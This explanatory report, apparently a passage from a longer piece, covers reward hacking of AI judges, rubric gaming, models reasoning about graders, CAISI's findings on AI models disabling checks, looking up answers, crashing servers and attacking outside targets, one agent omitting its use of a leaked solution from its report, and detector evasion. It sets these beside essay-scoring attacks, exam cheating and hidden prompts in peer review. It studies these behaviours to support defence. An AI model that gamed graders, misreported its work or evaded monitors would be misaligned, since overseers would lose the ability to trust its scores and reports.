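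The researchers then tested a range of judges on five sets of questions, using ten empty answers such as a lone punctuation mark. The table shows how often some of the judges accepted these answers as correct.

| Judge | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Small judge retrained on empty answers | 0.1% | 2.9% |

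Simpler remedies were unreliable. Having the judge reason first and taking the majority of five verdicts lowered the average false acceptance rate for Qwen2.5-72B to 50.9%, but raised it for the smaller Qwen2.5-7B from 12.6% to 40.4%. Hiding the question from Qwen2.5-72B, so that it saw only the answer and the reference, cut its false acceptances on school arithmetic from 87.6% to zero. The rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1% on general reasoning questions, where a judge often needs to see the question to mark fairly.

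### Which weaknesses training finds

A judge may have many weaknesses that training never exploits. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found*, predicted which trick a model would learn first from two quantities that a developer can measure beforehand. If the model writes *N* practice answers per training step, uses a trick in a share *p* of them, and the judge accepts the trick with probability *a*, then

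rewarded tricks per step = *N* × *p* × *a*

Suppose the model produces *N* = 256 answers per training step. A trick that appears in 2% of answers and fools the judge 60% of the time earns about three rewards per step. A trick that appears in only 0.5% of answers but fools the judge 90% of the time earns about one. Training is likely to reinforce the first trick sooner, although the second looks more serious in a test that measures only how often each trick fools the judge.

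Models learned to exploit the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, as predicted, the first trick was the one with the highest product. The trick that the judge accepted most often came first in only six of those runs.

Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. The training method generated eight answers to each problem and rewarded each answer relative to the group. If the judge accepts a share *q* of the eight, each accepted answer gets a push of

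√(7(1 − *q*)/(8*q*))

On a hard problem, a trick may be the only one of the eight answers that the judge accepts, and its push is then 2.47. If the judge accepts six, each gets a push of only 0.54. Developers should therefore watch most closely for cheating on problems the model can't yet solve.

A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor guide to whether models would learn to exploit it. Models learned to exploit one judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three of its runs on hard problems, but exploited the less accurate model it was built from (93.3%) in one. One small specialised judge accepted each of the 14 tricks on at most 0.4% of problems, and no model learned to exploit it. A general model released in 2026 accepted essentially one of the 14.

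These experiments used a small model, and the researchers had to plant the tricks in its earlier training because it almost never produced them on its own (19 times in 174,760 answers). In other runs, including the accidental collapse, tricks appeared without being planted. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model whose scores from a weak judge rose sharply while its accuracy on new problems peaked early. It had learned to add brackets and formatting tags. Restricting how training could change the model largely prevented this.

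### Satisfying the rubric

A stronger judge doesn't help if the rubric leaves out something important. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model trained on medical questions with a strong judge and a detailed rubric. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then compared its answers with those of the original model. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but judges of the same class preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged without it.

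*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) attributes the gap to the rubric, which put about 90% of its weight on including particular statements. The model learned to include more of them, and its answers became more complete but longer and less accurate. It could also earn marks for safety by adding a standard disclaimer.

A student who learns that examiners tick off keywords can do the same. The judges were applying the rubric as written, so a search for grading errors would have found few. Comparing the scores with an overall judgement made without the rubric exposed the problem, and a developer can repeat that comparison throughout training.

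*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes randomly omitting some of the rubric's criteria at each training step and scoring every answer to a given prompt on the ones that remain. A fixed template then earns rewards less reliably. But this method can't add a criterion that the rubric never included, such as a penalty for padding.

### Models that reason about their graders

Developers have begun to report that their models think about how they will be graded. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 mentions this tendency, says its effects appeared modest and calls it a trend worth watching. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, published the next month, examines it in detail, using a version of the model somewhat different from the one released.

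The model seldom wrote such thoughts down, so the researchers used a tool that translates its internal activity into words. In some coding exercises, especially those where another model graded its conduct, the translations often mentioned a grader. Most of these showed only that the model expected to be graded, but in some it seemed to be choosing its actions to please the grader. Both kinds became more common as training went on. The translations can include made-up details, so the researchers checked them against a simpler measure of internal activity, and the results broadly agreed.

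The researchers then suppressed the model's internal patterns associated with graders. The model became less likely to flag minor decisions as judgement calls, draw attention to its own good conduct or declare that it had followed instructions. Its conduct scores also fell, while the substance of its solutions seemed mostly unchanged. This experiment is better evidence of presentation gaming than the translations alone because the researchers changed the suspected cause and observed the effect. Anthropic found much less awareness of graders in ordinary use, and no sign that it caused serious misbehaviour.

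OpenAI calls reasoning about scoring or oversight *metagaming*. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI reports that this habit grew as its o3 model trained on difficult tasks. In tests of whether the model behaved as intended, the share of answers in which it wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this training included no such tests. The model also increasingly searched its surroundings for a grader.

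### What counts as cheating by a model

In late 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, searched its own records for cheating by models. Hamin and Edelman, writing for CAISI, say that a model cheats when it exploits a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluator built it, "solving the task in a way that subverts the validity of the measurement". The definition doesn't require intent, so it is closer to the grounds for invalidating an exam score than to a finding of misconduct. This suits AI models because their intentions are hard to establish.

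CAISI separates two kinds of cheating. In *solution contamination*, the model finds the answer, for instance in a published walkthrough. In *grader gaming*, it exploits a flaw in the scoring, for instance by disabling the checks that its code has to pass. An exam candidate who hides instructions in an essay is also gaming the grader.

| Benchmark | How models cheated | Attempts that succeeded by cheating |
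|---|---|---|
| Cybench (security puzzles) | Searched the internet for answers | At least 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | Looked up later versions of the code | At least 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks | At least 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (known security flaws) | Crashed the server instead of exploiting the flaw | At least 4.8% |

These rates are low, but they are minimums for the models CAISI had tested by 2025. According to Forkast, a news site, the independent testing group METR detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested. METR concluded that none of its measurements of that model's abilities was robust.

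### Exam security for models

Questions and answers also need to be kept private when the submitter is an AI model. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes coding agents that found saved results from earlier tests in their working folders and copied the expected answers. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends deleting such files and restricting internet access. CAISI now runs coding tests offline, but lets models visit approved sites in security tests because human experts would look things up for those tasks too.

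CAISI also suggests extra tests that the model can't see. If a program has to add two numbers and the visible test uses 2 and 3, a model could pass by always printing 5. A hidden test with 4 and 9 would catch it. Evaluators also have to prevent the model from extracting information about hidden tests, as GPT-5.6 Sol did with some of its intermediate submissions to METR.

A developer can't limit trial gradings during training, because training consists of repeated grading. Each of Lyu and colleagues' runs involved 76,800 graded answers. The developer can still hold back a second grader and never use it to supply rewards, just as an operator might keep one hidden from authors.

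Clear rules seem to matter even more for models than for people. One of CAISI's old prompts told models not to look up further details of a security flaw, although CAISI thought it reasonable for them to download and inspect the affected software. The new prompt allows them to do so, forbids looking up ready-made attacks, and warns that crashing the server counts as a failure. The clearer wording reduced false alarms when CAISI reviewed the logs.

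The wording of instructions can greatly change a model's behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute gave the model difficult security challenges in a simulated environment. The model attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 attempts when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Even two violations would be too many if the targets were real.

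### Reading the logs

An evaluator can record every command an AI model runs, whereas an exam board sees only a candidate's answers and perhaps some video. CAISI has several models review these logs independently, combines their verdicts, and has people check the flagged cases. It deliberately made its first reviewers too sensitive, including one that flagged every internet search, then refined the criteria after people had looked at the results. The reviewers became much more reliable when given the intended solution and examples of what did and didn't count as cheating.

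Reviewers need testing on logs that nobody used to tune them. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a judge agreed with human labels 80% of the time on the 15 folders used to adjust its instructions, but only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54 projects. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers another check, a testbed that plants a known bias in a grader so that researchers know what a detector should find when a model learns to exploit that bias.

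A model's own explanation of its work is weak evidence of how it did the work. In one case from the Mythos 5 system card, a coding agent found the finished solution in the project's version history, which the instructions hadn't forbidden it to read. In its visible reasoning, the agent presented its use of the solution as ordinary engineering, and it didn't mention that use in its final report.

Investigators can make up for this by rerunning the task with the loophole closed, as many times as they like. Unlike a person retaking an exam, a fresh copy of the model has neither learned nor forgotten anything since the first run.

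Without a rerun, evaluators have to decide how to score the cheating. Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on 10 and fails 50. Its score is 50% if the evaluator ignores the cheating, 44% if the evaluator discards the ten tasks, and 40% if the evaluator counts them as failures. CAISI suggests discarding when violations are rare and building automatic failure into the scoring when they are common. But discarding favors a model that cheats mainly on tasks it can't solve, because it removes likely failures from the score. Automatic failure is safer for a leaderboard, provided the model was told the rule.

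Independent checking also works well when the submitter is a model, if outsiders can see the logs. SWE-bench publishes logs from its leaderboard, so when people discovered that models could find solutions in a project's version history, others could check how much this had affected the results. CAISI suggests publishing a representative sample when the rest of a test has to stay private. CAISI also learned from other evaluators' logs that they had run the same benchmark without internet access, while CAISI had allowed it, which made the scores hard to compare.

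### Penalising the developer or the model

Leaderboard operators can remove a cheating model or publish what it did, and the model's developer then loses publicity. The condition for deterring an author also applies to a developer, but a developer may not know that its model cheats. The most useful effect of a penalty may therefore be to make developers check their models before submitting them.

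Giving a finished model a zero for cheating doesn't deter it, because the score doesn't change the model. A zero during training does change the model, but it makes cheating less rewarding only when the cheating is detected.

Suppose a model can solve a hard problem honestly 20% of the time. An obvious trick fools the grader 60% of the time, but a detector catches it 90% of the time and cancels the reward. A subtle trick fools the grader 50% of the time, and the detector catches it only 10% of the time. If the grader and detector err independently, the average rewards are:

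| Approach | Without the detector | With the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Obvious trick | 0.60 | 0.06 |
| Subtle trick | 0.50 | 0.45 |

With the detector's penalty, honesty gets a higher reward than the obvious trick, but the subtle trick gets the highest reward. Lyu and colleagues' formula implies that training can reinforce the subtle trick only if the model sometimes tries it. The penalty may therefore work well on a model that never tries the subtle trick and badly on a more capable one that does.

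The evidence from real models is mixed. OpenAI warns that training against a model's written reasoning, or against measures of its internal activity, may teach it to avoid detection. OpenAI also reports figures for o3 before and after later training, which included training in good behaviour. In a test that pressed the model to falsify records, misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%, and visible reasoning about oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. The model may have become more honest, or it may have stopped writing such thoughts down. On an impossible coding task, visible reasoning about oversight hardly changed. In a third test, which gave the model a reason to underperform deliberately, both such reasoning and misconduct increased.

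In simulations of 54,218 coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misconduct than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra showed awareness of being tested more often (9.6% of tasks compared with 2.8%), but the reduction was about as large on tasks where neither model showed such awareness. This makes it less likely that Astra was behaving well only because it was being tested. However, the monitor that flagged misconduct relied on the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning was less likely than earlier models' to reveal misconduct, so part of the reduction could be misconduct that the monitor missed.

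*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) found mostly mild side effects when a lie detector helped supervise training. The smallest model in one family began nearly every answer by apologizing and saying it had something to disclose. Many of those answers were truthful, but the model had evidently also learned that sounding candid was rewarded.

Closing a loophole is safer than penalising its use, because it removes the reward for both hidden and open cheating. When a loophole can't be closed, the developer should keep at least one detector out of training. If flags from the detector used in training fall but flags from the reserved one don't, the model has probably learned to evade the first and is still cheating.

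## How attack and defence have adapted to each other

A model can learn to evade a detector within a single training run, but people and institutions take years to adapt to each other. The longest record of this slower adaptation comes from essay-scoring software.

### Essay scoring since 2001

Ellis Page, who developed automated essay scoring in the 1960s, accepted that a computer couldn't judge whether a student had chosen the right word. It could count uncommon words, which better writers probably use more often. ETS's e-rater still relied on such indirect measures decades later, and a candidate can use uncommon words without writing well.

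ETS looked for such weaknesses in its own scoring program, e-rater. In *Stumping E-Rater*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001) invited specialists in writing, linguistics and software to submit essays that would score higher or lower than they deserved. Raising a score proved easier than lowering one. According to Zhang (2013), in *Contrasting Automated and Human Scoring of Essays*, one essay that repeated several paragraphs 37 times got the highest score from e-rater and the lowest from human readers.

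The National Council of Teachers of English, which opposes machine scoring, reports the overall results in *Machine Scoring Fails the Test*. Two human readers' scores were within a point of each other 92% of the time, while e-rater's score was within a point of a human's 65% of the time. The specialists were trying to cause disagreement, so the 65% figure is little evidence of e-rater's accuracy on ordinary essays.

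Powers, Burstein and colleagues explain in *Stumping e-rater* (2014) that later versions of e-rater flagged this kind of repetition and sent the essay straight to a human reader. Check scoring on the GRE also required a human to read every essay, which was expensive. More than 655,000 people took the test in 2012 and wrote two essays each, so ETS had to pay for at least 1.3 million human readings.

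The next attack came from outside in 2014, when Les Perelman of MIT and three undergraduates built the BABEL Generator, a program that turns one to three keywords into grammatical nonsense full of long, rare words. Perelman (2020) says in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* that they built it in four weeks, meeting once a week. They got e-rater's scores by paying for ETS's online GRE practice tests. Of 38 nonsense essays, 16 received the top score, and 14 of those 16 were between 950 and 999 words long. Pearson, another testing company, had refused to let Perelman try its program in 2012 because he wanted to show "why it doesn't work".

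ETS published its response four years after the generator appeared. Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018), in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, trained a detector on BABEL essays and real ones. It correctly classified all 41,260 essays in the test set. It also flagged only 76 of 434,656 essays from real exams, according to the paper's summary, though the paper's breakdown by task adds up to 90. Human readers had given all but one of the flagged essays the lowest score or judged them unscorable.

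The researchers also tried a more general detector, which measured how closely the words in an essay related to one another and might have caught other tricks too. On two of the five essay tasks, the best cutoff would have caught at least 98% of the nonsense while flagging at most 2% of real essays. But on a task that asked candidates to compare two sources, catching 80% of the nonsense would have meant flagging at least 20% of real essays. The general detector was much less accurate than the one built for a single trick.

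Perelman called the new detector a solution in search of a problem, because no candidate can run the generator in an exam room. Cahill and colleagues also doubted that any student would write such nonsense in an exam. Perelman argued, without testing it, that the detector would almost certainly miss students who had learned to pad their essays and memorise rare words. Cahill and colleagues warned that a mixture of nonsense and sensible text would be harder to detect.

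ETS's fix protected only the programs that used it, and students elsewhere were still using the tricks from 2001. Ravitch (2018), in *robo grading student essays is garbage*, quotes a news report about Utah, where only machines graded the state's tests. Some students wrote one good paragraph and copied it four times to make a five-paragraph essay. One filled a page with the letter "b" and got a good score.

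Language models then removed the need for tricks. In about 2018, even untrained readers could easily recognise a machine-made essay, according to *Detection of AI-generated Essays in Writing Assessments* (2023). Now a candidate with access to a chatbot can submit a fluent one. This is cheating rather than manipulation of the grader, but scoring systems now have to screen for it too.

### Exams at home since 2020

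In response to the pandemic, the Law School Admission Council (LSAC), which runs the LSAT for American law schools, and the Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA) began letting candidates take exams at home while someone supervised them online. LSAC kept the option afterwards, and from August 2023 candidates could choose between home and a test centre, according to WTOP's *The LSAT Moves to In-Person Only* (2026).

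Cheating on the LSAT became a business. Bloomberg Law's *Wake Up Call* (2025), summarising a Reuters investigation, describes Chinese websites that charged $8,000 or more for a nearly perfect score. Their operators hired groups of people to take the test and memorise questions, then compiled and sold the questions. They also photographed exams with hidden cameras. Krinsky, in *Temporarily Suspending Online LSAT Testing in Mainland China*, writes for LSAC that these businesses were becoming "increasingly aggressive" and also sold cheating services for other exams.

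LSAC first suspended online testing in mainland China, where it thought cheating was worst. The last test there took place in October 2025. According to the ABA Journal, LSAC has no test centres there, so honest candidates could no longer take the exam on the mainland. LSAC also reportedly built new tests with more unscored sections from earlier exams, which would make stolen questions less valuable. FindLaw reports that some security experts thought the suspension too narrow because the cheating wasn't confined to China.

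On 11 February 2026, LSAC announced that almost everyone would have to take the LSAT at a test centre from August 2026, with exceptions for some medical needs and for extreme hardship in reaching a centre. Krinsky, in *Evolving How We Deliver the LSAT to Increase Test Security*, gives security as the main reason, but also expects fewer technical failures and fewer score holds, which delay a result while LSAC checks it. Remote candidates made up about 40% of the total but accounted for most of the holds, so they were more than 1.5 times as likely as candidates at a centre to have a score held. The difference could reflect more cheating at home or more false alarms from remote supervision.

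ACCA had already begun the same move back to exam centres. It stopped selling most remote on-demand exams on 4 November 2025 and moved its scheduled exams to centres in March 2026, according to its *FAQs on the limited availability of remote exams*. Candidates in countries without a centre can still take exams at home. ACCA says it made the change because of concern about security "as technology evolves". Its chief executive, Helen Brand, said that cheating systems were advancing faster than the safeguards could, according to City AM's *Accountancy body reverts to in-person exams over AI cheating fears*. In Semafor's *Accountancy exams go in-person as AI cheating soars* (2025), one student said that candidates photographed the questions and had an AI answer them.

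Honest candidates have to spend more time travelling because of the change. PQ Magazine's *Remote exams U-turn* quotes ACCA students who said that Northern Ireland had one centre and that Devon and Cornwall had none. One student faced a 280-mile round trip. Exceptions reduce this burden, but cheats can try to exploit them. ACCA cancels the result of anyone who takes a remote exam in a different country from the one they chose when booking, presumably because some people would otherwise claim to live where there is no centre.

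Neither organisation's announcement includes an estimate of how much cheating the move will prevent. Some ACCA students planned to see whether pass rates fell in March 2026, but longer journeys or unfamiliar rooms could also cause a fall. Comparing people who had previously taken exams at home with people who had always used a centre would be more informative. If only the first group's results fell, and fell most on the papers with the most suspicious remote results, cheating would be a more likely explanation than bad luck or a harder exam.

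### AI peer review since 2024

Peer review has gone through a similar number of moves in two years, but few of them were clearly responses to the move before.

| Date | Move | Was it a response? |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | A scientist suggests hidden prompts on social media | Yes, to harsh machine-written reviews |
| July 2025 | Searches find hidden prompts in 18 preprints | Many of the authors had probably copied the idea |
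| From July 2025 | Conferences ban hidden prompts and add automated checks | Yes, to the hidden prompts |
| 2026 | Experiments raise scores by rewording papers | No sign that authors switched because of the bans |
| 2026 | ICML, and later NeurIPS, plant markers | Yes, but to reviewers' use of AI |
| November 2026 | A publisher retracts an article containing a hidden prompt | The authors had used a method that was already notorious |

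Researchers testing AI reviewers reworded the papers in these experiments, so the table doesn't show that authors turned to rewording after conferences banned hidden text. This line of work didn't begin as a way around the bans either, since other researchers had already shown in 2025 that small changes of wording could influence an AI reviewer. Rewording is still attractive because, as Yang and colleagues point out, it breaks no current conference policy.

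In their survey, Wang and colleagues distinguish manipulation from evasion. Rewording a paper to influence a grader is manipulation, and it becomes evasion only if the author does it to get around a safeguard. They found plenty of evidence of manipulation and of new rules, but studies rarely followed whether participants changed their behaviour because of a rule, or whether the institution then changed its safeguards. Of the steps that can occur within a single round of reviewing, this one has the least evidence.

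A conference that has kept its original uploads could fill part of this gap. It could run the same scan for hidden text on papers from before and after its ban, then compare the change with the change over the same period at a conference that introduced its ban a year later. If it counted only the cases organisers caught at the time, it could not tell a change in behaviour from a change in how hard they looked.

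The planted markers were partly a response to the weakness of ordinary AI-text detectors. In a 2026 NeurIPS audit of 969 position papers, a detector gave 28.2% of the papers its maximum score when run on whole documents. When run on 100-word passages, it flagged 12.7% with high confidence, so the choice of setting changed the result for at least 150 papers.

### Detectors that survive publicity

Some detectors stop working once their targets know about them, as security specialists often assume of detectors in general. Zhou and colleagues' detect-and-score defence caught 99 of 100 injected instructions, but only 24 of 100 when a model wrote the instructions to evade it.

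A detector loses value as more people adapt to it. If a tenth of manipulators switched to the evasive instructions, the detector would catch about 92% of all attempts. If half of them switched, it would catch 62%, and if nine in ten did, 32%. An operator who tests the detector only against the evasive attack will therefore underestimate the share it catches in its first year, while testing only against the ordinary attack will overestimate the share it catches later.

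People can be slow to adapt. ICML's markers caught hundreds of reviewers even though the method was public for almost the whole review period.

Detectors of AI-written essays may also stay useful for longer than expected as new models appear. *AI-generated Essays* (2024) found that detectors trained on one model's essays could often identify other models' essays with high accuracy. However, ETS's *AI assisted writing implications for automated scoring* predicts that detectors will need continuous updating. Identifying another model's essays is also easier than identifying an essay that a candidate has rewritten to avoid detection.

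Detectors are most likely to last when they check for something the trick depends on. A candidate who knows that e-rater flags repeated paragraphs has to stop repeating them to avoid the flag. Similarly, an attacker can't hide text from people without creating a mismatch with the visible page, which a detector can check for. Detectors that look for familiar phrases, or for BABEL's extreme vocabulary, are easier to evade because the attacker can change those features and keep most of the benefit.

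### Attackers who keep using crude methods

Attackers are also thought to move towards methods that look like honest work. This would make sense for a well-informed attacker. Coaching for e-rater fits the pattern, since a rare word in an essay doesn't show why the student used it.

Many attackers don't behave this way. The Utah students copied whole paragraphs 17 years after ETS published a warning about repetition. The retracted biomechanics article contained hidden text more than a year after the practice became a scandal. Crude methods survive where nobody checks for them, and people who copy a trick often don't know what defences exist. An operator should therefore keep old checks running after more sophisticated attackers have moved on to other methods, especially if each check costs little.

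Remote exams don't fit the pattern either, because the cheating was hard to detect from the answers from the start. A correct answer from a stolen list looks like any other correct answer. A supervisor might notice the camera or the phone, so cheats had to get better at hiding what they did in the room. LSAC and ACCA therefore changed where candidates take the exam and kept the questions in the same form.

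### Sellers and free copies

Organised sellers can greatly increase the share of cheats who know how to evade a detector. A lone candidate has little reason to spend $50,000 on defeating an exam's security, but a business that charges $8,000 per customer can recover that sum from seven customers. It can then sell the same method to people who could never have developed it themselves.

Coaching may have had a similar effect on essay scores. Perelman cites ETS researchers who found that e-rater scored GRE essays from mainland China more than half a point higher, on average, than human readers did. They suggested that coaching schools there might be teaching students to memorise long passages that e-rater would score highly but a human would recognise as slightly off topic. E-rater's difficulty in detecting some grammatical errors could also explain part of the gap.

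But a trick can spread without anyone selling it. Authors seem to have copied hidden prompts from one another for free, and a chatbot gave ACCA candidates much of what they would once have had to buy from an expert. Operators should watch how easily a method spreads, whether or not anyone charges for it, because a free prompt on social media could reach more submitters than an expensive service.

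A seller's customers tend to submit similar work, which makes them easier to catch than a lone cheat. Perelman mentions that decades ago, readers at Brooklyn College found a batch of essays that used "however", "accordingly" and "therefore" in the same order, paragraph after paragraph. An AI grader that scores each essay separately would miss this pattern, so the operator also has to compare submissions with each other.

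### What a change of format can do

The strongest evidence for changing the format comes from the GRE. Check scoring made it unlikely that either the 37 repetitions or a page of BABEL nonsense would earn a good mark on the real exam. ETS had adopted check scoring before anyone invented the trick it protected against. The BABEL detector arrived years after the generator and dealt only with that method.

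Test centres are a weaker example. They make it harder to use a phone or have a friend in the room, but the TOEIC fraud in Britain took place in test centres. The LSAT questions sold on websites were photographed in centres as well as at home. Krinsky calls in-person testing "not a panacea", and LSAC is continuing its other security measures. Returning to centres mostly replaces new attacks with older ones that exam organisers understand better.

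An operator of AI peer review could require authors to submit the code, logs and records of each run along with the paper. Wang and colleagues describe a controlled study in which access to this extra material raised auditors' accuracy in checking AI-generated research from 55% to 82%. Authors would gain less from rewording an abstract if the grader also checked this material, because rewording can't make a failed experiment run successfully. However, the study didn't involve authors who were trying to deceive the auditors, and a determined author could fabricate logs. The requirement would also burden honest researchers, and it wouldn't suit a philosophy paper or a study based on confidential medical records.

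### When to change the format

An operator has the clearest reason to change the evaluation format when the best available attack leaves nothing for a detector to find. This is already true of rewording an abstract and of answering from a stolen list of questions. Against such attacks, a better detector will mostly flag more honest people, and the operator would do better to add independent human scores, change the questions or ask for evidence that is harder to fake.

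A run of short-lived repairs is another warning. Cahill and colleagues describe a common pattern in which someone finds a trick and developers then block it. An operator can check whether the repairs work by giving testers the same time and budget to attack each new version. Suppose the best attack succeeds 50% of the time, a repair cuts this to 10%, and a month later testers have raised it to 48%. If the same thing happens after the next two repairs, a fourth will probably not help much. If testers instead need three months and reach only 20%, the repairs are making attacks harder and the format may be worth keeping.

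The operator should also track the burden that detection places on honest submitters. Delayed results, extra readings and appeals can eventually become more of a burden than a new format would be. LSAC could compare score holds at home and in test centres because it had offered both since 2023. But candidates had chosen where to take the exam, and those who intended to cheat may have preferred home. For a fairer comparison, an operator can randomly assign volunteers to the old or new format for one round before deciding whether to switch.

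When cheating services are sold openly, an operator can get some evidence of whether a defence works by watching what the sellers offer. If they keep their prices and guarantees after a new detector appears, the detector probably hasn't made their work much harder. Sellers may lie about their guarantees, so the operator should check them by having investigators buy the service and submit the result under controlled conditions.

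Honest candidates need notice to arrange travel, so an operator can't change the format without warning. LSAC announced its change six months ahead and still allowed remote tests in April and June 2026, which gave anyone who planned to cheat at home two more opportunities. ACCA also honoured remote exams that students had already bought. During the notice period, an operator can add supervisors and new questions to the last rounds under the old format, when people who rely on its weaknesses have the most reason to hurry.
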